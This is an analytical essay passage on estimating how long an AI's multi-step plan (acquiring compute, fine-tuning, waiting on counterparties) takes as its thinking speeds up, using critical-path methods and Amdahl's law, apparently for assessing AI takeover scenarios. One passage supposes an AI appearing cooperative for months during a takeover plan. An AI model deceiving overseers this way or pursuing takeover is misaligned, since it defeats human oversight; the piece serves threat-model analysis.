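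If the AI does the steps one after another, the plan takes 1,100 hours (46 days) at k = 1 and 506 hours (21 days) at k = 100. Thinking 100 times faster makes the plan only 2.2 times faster. The share of time spent waiting rises from 45% to 99%.

Writing software is the longest step at k = 1 and the second shortest at k = 100. The time spent waiting for counterparties barely changes, and it makes up nearly half of the plan's total time at k = 100.

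### Adding the dependencies

In most plans, some steps can run at the same time. Suppose step B needs A, C can start at once, D needs both B and C, and E needs D. To find how long the plan takes, an analyst works forward from the start and schedules each step to begin as soon as all the steps it needs have finished.

At k = 1, the software is ready at hour 540. The compute has been ready since hour 140, so it doesn't delay anything. Fine-tuning runs until hour 670, and the counterparties finish at hour 960. The critical path is A, B, D, E.

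At k = 100, the software is ready after 45 hours, but the compute takes 120.2 hours. Fine-tuning ends at hour 220.5 and the plan at hour 461. The critical path is now C, D, E, so neither the design nor the software affects the finishing time.

The path changes at k = 6, where the software and the compute are ready at the same moment. Beyond that, writing software faster doesn't shorten the plan, because the finished software has to wait for the compute. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, defines *total float* as the time a step can slip before it delays the whole project. At k = 100, the software has 75 hours of total float.

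*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift at a real software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. They didn't reach that target until the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and demand for review had outgrown what the reviewers could do. To keep up, the company relied more on automated review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm by that measure.

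### Calculating the world-speed share

The *world-speed share* is the fraction of the critical path that consists of waiting. If W is the waiting time on that path and H the thinking time at k = 1, then:

world-speed share = W / (W + H/k)

An analyst has to find the critical path again for each value of k, because the path can change, and W and H change with it. In the invented plan, the critical path at k = 1 takes 380 hours of waiting and 580 of thinking, so waiting is 40% of the total. At k = 100, the critical path takes 460 hours of waiting and one of thinking, so waiting is 99.8%.

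Using the old path would also overstate the maximum gain. Amdahl's law applied to the path at k = 1 gives 960/380, or 2.5. The true maximum is 960/460, or 2.1, because the wait for compute becomes the bottleneck before thinking time reaches zero.

Now suppose the AI can approach the counterparties as soon as the design is finished, so that E needs only A. The plan takes 670 hours at k = 1 and 242.5 at k = 100:

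| Speed-up k | Length if E follows D | World-speed share | Length if E needs only A | World-speed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 hours | 40% | 670 hours | 21% |
| 10 | 470 hours | 98% | 265 hours | 91% |
| 100 | 461 hours | 99.8% | 242.5 hours | 99% |
| Unlimited | 460 hours | 100% | 240 hours | 100% |

With the steps in this order, the critical path at k = 1 is A, B and D, and most of that time is spent writing software. At k = 100, the critical path is A and E, and nearly all of the time is spent waiting for counterparties.

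An AI that already thinks a hundred times faster would save one hour of the original plan by thinking infinitely fast, and 218.5 hours by contacting the counterparties earlier. Better planning would therefore save it far more time than extra speed, even though speed saved more at the start.

Both versions have a world-speed share of at least 99% at k = 100, yet one takes 19 days and the other ten. A high share means that faster thinking won't shorten the plan much further, but the plan may already be short.

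### Four ways to reduce a wait

In the invented plan, the AI starts looking for compute before it finishes the software. If it waited until the software was done, the plan would take 506 hours at k = 100 instead of 461. Starting early therefore saves 45 hours, compared with 140 at k = 1. The saving is smaller at k = 100 because a head start can't save more time than the work it overlaps with takes, and faster thinking shortens that work.

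Starting early costs money if the compute sits idle, as it would for 400 hours at k = 1. The AI may also order the wrong amount, since it hasn't written the software yet. It can't start at all if it doesn't know what to ask for.

Sometimes the AI can guess what an earlier step will produce and begin the next one. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for when this pays, where P is the chance that the guess is good enough:

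expected gain = P × value of the time saved − (1 − P) × cost of the wasted work

Suppose a correct guess saves 45 hours worth $50 each, and a wrong one wastes $2,000 of computing. Guessing is then worthwhile if P, the chance that the guess is correct, is above 47%. It is just worthwhile if the earlier step will choose between two equally likely options, but not if it will choose among three.

As with guessing ahead in a working session, a wrong guess must leave no lasting effects. Fareed lets a step with outside effects start early if repeating it gives the same final result, or if the AI can hold back the output until it has checked the guess, for example by saving a message as a draft.

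Running E at the same time as B, C and D saves the most time in the invented plan. This works only if the counterparties don't need to see the fine-tuned model. If their answers turn out to depend on it, the AI has to ask them again and loses some or all of the time saved.

Project managers call this *fast tracking*. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* warns that it can overload the people or machines involved and lower the quality of the work. The simple critical-path calculation also assumes unlimited resources. Two training runs that need the same GPUs can't run at the same time, even if the chart shows them in parallel. In Zhou and colleagues' *Athanor* experiment, the agents were mostly idle but their GPUs weren't, so starting more jobs would mainly have created a queue.

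The reordered plan can't take less than 240 hours unless the wait for counterparties gets shorter, because overlapping the waits doesn't shorten the longest one.

Repeating a step in parallel and taking the first success uses spare capacity to shorten delays. Vulimiri, Godfrey and colleagues tested this on computer networks in *Low Latency via Redundancy* (2013) by sending the same request to several servers and using whichever answer arrived first.

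How much time the AI saves by asking several people at once depends on why the wait is long. Suppose a reply takes 240 hours on average and its timing is random, so that however long a person has already taken, they are equally likely to answer in the next hour. If the AI asks five such people, the first reply takes 48 hours on average. But if 200 of the 240 hours are a fixed procedure and only 40 are random in this way, asking five people reduces the average wait only to 208 hours. *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems* (2015) describes the same effect for computing tasks, where redundancy helps less when durations are less random.

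Each added copy also brings a smaller gain than the last. In one calculated example in *Efficient Straggler Replication in Large-scale Parallel Computing* (2015), one or two extra copies of the slowest tasks cut a job's expected time from 70 units to about 15. Total computing time fell too, because the system stopped the remaining copies of a task as soon as one finished. According to *Straggler Mitigation at Scale* (2019), copying tasks reduces delay without adding computing time only if very long tasks are common. In its model, more than about a third of the tasks that run past any given duration must run for at least twice that duration.

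An AI can't cancel duplicate attempts as cleanly when they involve people. If it places the same order with five sellers and all of them accept, four will want to know why it cancelled. Repetition also fails if all the attempts share a weakness. A GPU shortage can delay every provider at once, and identical copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

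An AI might avoid a wait by choosing a different route, such as giving a model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, or using the compute it already has instead of getting more. This can remove the whole wait, but the AI has to do without whatever the slower route would have provided. GAO makes the same point about cutting a project's scope, saying that some of the scope has to stay because it is the reason for doing the project.

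Avoiding only part of a wait can also help, as long as it saves more time than it adds. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) gives an invented example from chip design, in which writing a change takes 20 units of time, checking it takes 70 and coordination takes 10. Writing 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.23 times faster. If the engineers can also reuse three-quarters of their earlier checks, which adds 4 units of record-keeping, the job becomes 3.08 times faster. But if the change affects everything, they have to repeat every check and still keep the records, so the job is only 1.18 times faster.

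### Changing one step

How much time the AI saves by removing or shortening a step depends on the rest of the plan. The table shows the effect, at k = 100, of dropping the fine-tuning or of cutting the counterparties' wait from ten days to one. Without D, E follows B and C in the first order.

| Version of the plan | E comes last | E needs only A |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | 461 hours | 242.5 hours |
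| Without fine-tuning | 360.7 hours | 242.5 hours |
| Counterparties take one day | 245 hours | 220.5 hours |
| Both changes | 144.7 hours | 120.2 hours |

Dropping the fine-tuning saves 100 hours in the first order but nothing in the second, where it happens during a longer wait. Faster counterparties save 216 hours in the first order but only 22 in the second, because compute and fine-tuning then become the longer wait.

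In the second order, each change alone saves at most 22 hours, but the two together save 122 hours. An analyst who tested one change at a time would therefore underestimate how much shorter this plan could be.

Dropping one step can also make another unnecessary. If the AI wanted the compute only for fine-tuning, dropping D removes C as well. The plan then takes 285.5 hours with E last, compared with 360.7 hours if the AI still needs the compute for something else.

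### Checking someone else's estimate

A scenario's author may already have given a total such as "three weeks". Four questions help an analyst judge it.

Each wait needs a source that matches the task. The 240 hours for counterparties in the invented plan have no source, so every total that includes them is only an illustration. *SPORK* and *ETA* both include timings from τ²-bench, a test in which agents use a company's databases, and both made each tool call last at least two seconds. Tools took 16% of the time in one and 4.1% in the other. Slower hardware or longer reasoning could explain the gap. At the lower figure, removing the waits would make the agent only 1.04 times faster. But if the same agent thought a hundred times faster, waiting would take up 81% of its time, so an analyst who had read only the lower figure might underestimate how much waiting matters.

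*Is the wait on the critical path?* GAO notes that people often call an activity critical because it is important or takes a long time, but neither puts it on the critical path. Some activities should never be on the path, because they last as long as the work they support. For example, an AI might have to appear cooperative throughout a takeover plan, which could take months without making the plan any longer. An estimate may also include weeks on the critical path that don't correspond to any step.

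*Does the baseline state k?* "Four times faster" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* covers how to interpret such a figure from Anthropic. On one straightforward reading, the model is worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. This doesn't measure how fast the model thinks or mean projects finish four times sooner.

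The estimated speedup also depends on the formula used. In July 2026, METR considered a standard economic model in which research output depends on coding and other work, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. If coding takes half the time and AI produces four times as much code, output doubles in this model. Amdahl's law gives a gain of only 1.6 times, because it assumes that every unit of research still needs the same amount of other work. With unlimited code, the gain under Amdahl's law stops at 2 times, while in the economic model it has no limit. Anyone estimating how long the plan would take should therefore explain whether extra thinking can replace some of the waiting.

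The author may have overlooked a faster route. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one commenter imagines evolution insisting that nobody could build an aeroplane in a thousand years because its own methods take millions. People succeeded by using faster methods. An AI might likewise plan around any step that takes months.

Newman, who wrote the post, replied that the AI models of the time were nowhere near able to plan around their own limitations. Replying to a different comment, Newman gave the example of 200 research activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI can't speed up ten of them, those ten account for at least 1% of the work, so the whole can't go more than 100 times faster. Newman conceded that better choices elsewhere, such as which experiments to run, could partly make up for this. The two positions are compatible because Newman's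 limit assumes a fixed list of activities, while the commenter's AI changes the list. An estimate that relies on the limit should explain why the slow activities can't be avoided, and one that relies on a faster route should describe that route and include the time spent waiting along it.

### Why the answer is a range

A single total doesn't show how uncertain the waits are. Renting a few hundred GPUs could take from a day to five months. With every other number in the first version of the plan unchanged, the plan takes between 16 and 164 days at k = 100, depending on how long the rental takes.

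Adding up the most likely length of each step also tends to give too early a date, because a step that needs several things can't start until the last of them is ready. If the software and the compute each have an independent 60% chance of being ready by a certain day, the chance that fine-tuning can start by then is only 36%.

GAO's example schedule for building a house shows how large this effect can be. The most likely durations give a finishing date of 10 February. In thousands of simulated runs, with each duration drawn at random from a range, the house is finished by that date only about 7% of the time, and the median finishing date is 25 February. Adding specific risks, such as late materials, moves the median to 31 March.

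The range gets wider when waits share a cause. If GPUs are scarce, both finding them and getting a second batch for fine-tuning may take longer than expected. In the house example, linking related trades hardly changed the middle date, but it moved the date with an 80% chance of success from 4 March to 9 March.

Some waits can also end in failure. Suppose the counterparties in the first version have a 30% chance of refusing, and the AI then needs another 240.5 hours to find others who agree. The plan has a 70% chance of taking 461 hours and a 30% chance of taking 701.5 hours. The average is 533 hours, but neither outcome has that length, so it is better to report both outcomes and their chances.

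Even a carefully estimated range can miss the actual date. In 2009, GAO simulated the construction of a hospital in Las Vegas and concluded that the government should expect to accept it between March and May 2012. The government accepted it on 14 December 2011, after the official deadline of August 2011 but earlier than in at least 90% of the simulations.

A duration therefore means little unless the plan is specified. The invented plan would last 16 to 164 days, depending mainly on the GPU market, if the AI works at 100 times human speed, fine-tunes on rented GPUs, and deals with counterparties who take ten days after seeing the result. If the AI needs neither the GPUs nor the fine-tuning and can contact the counterparties once the design is ready, the plan would take about ten days.
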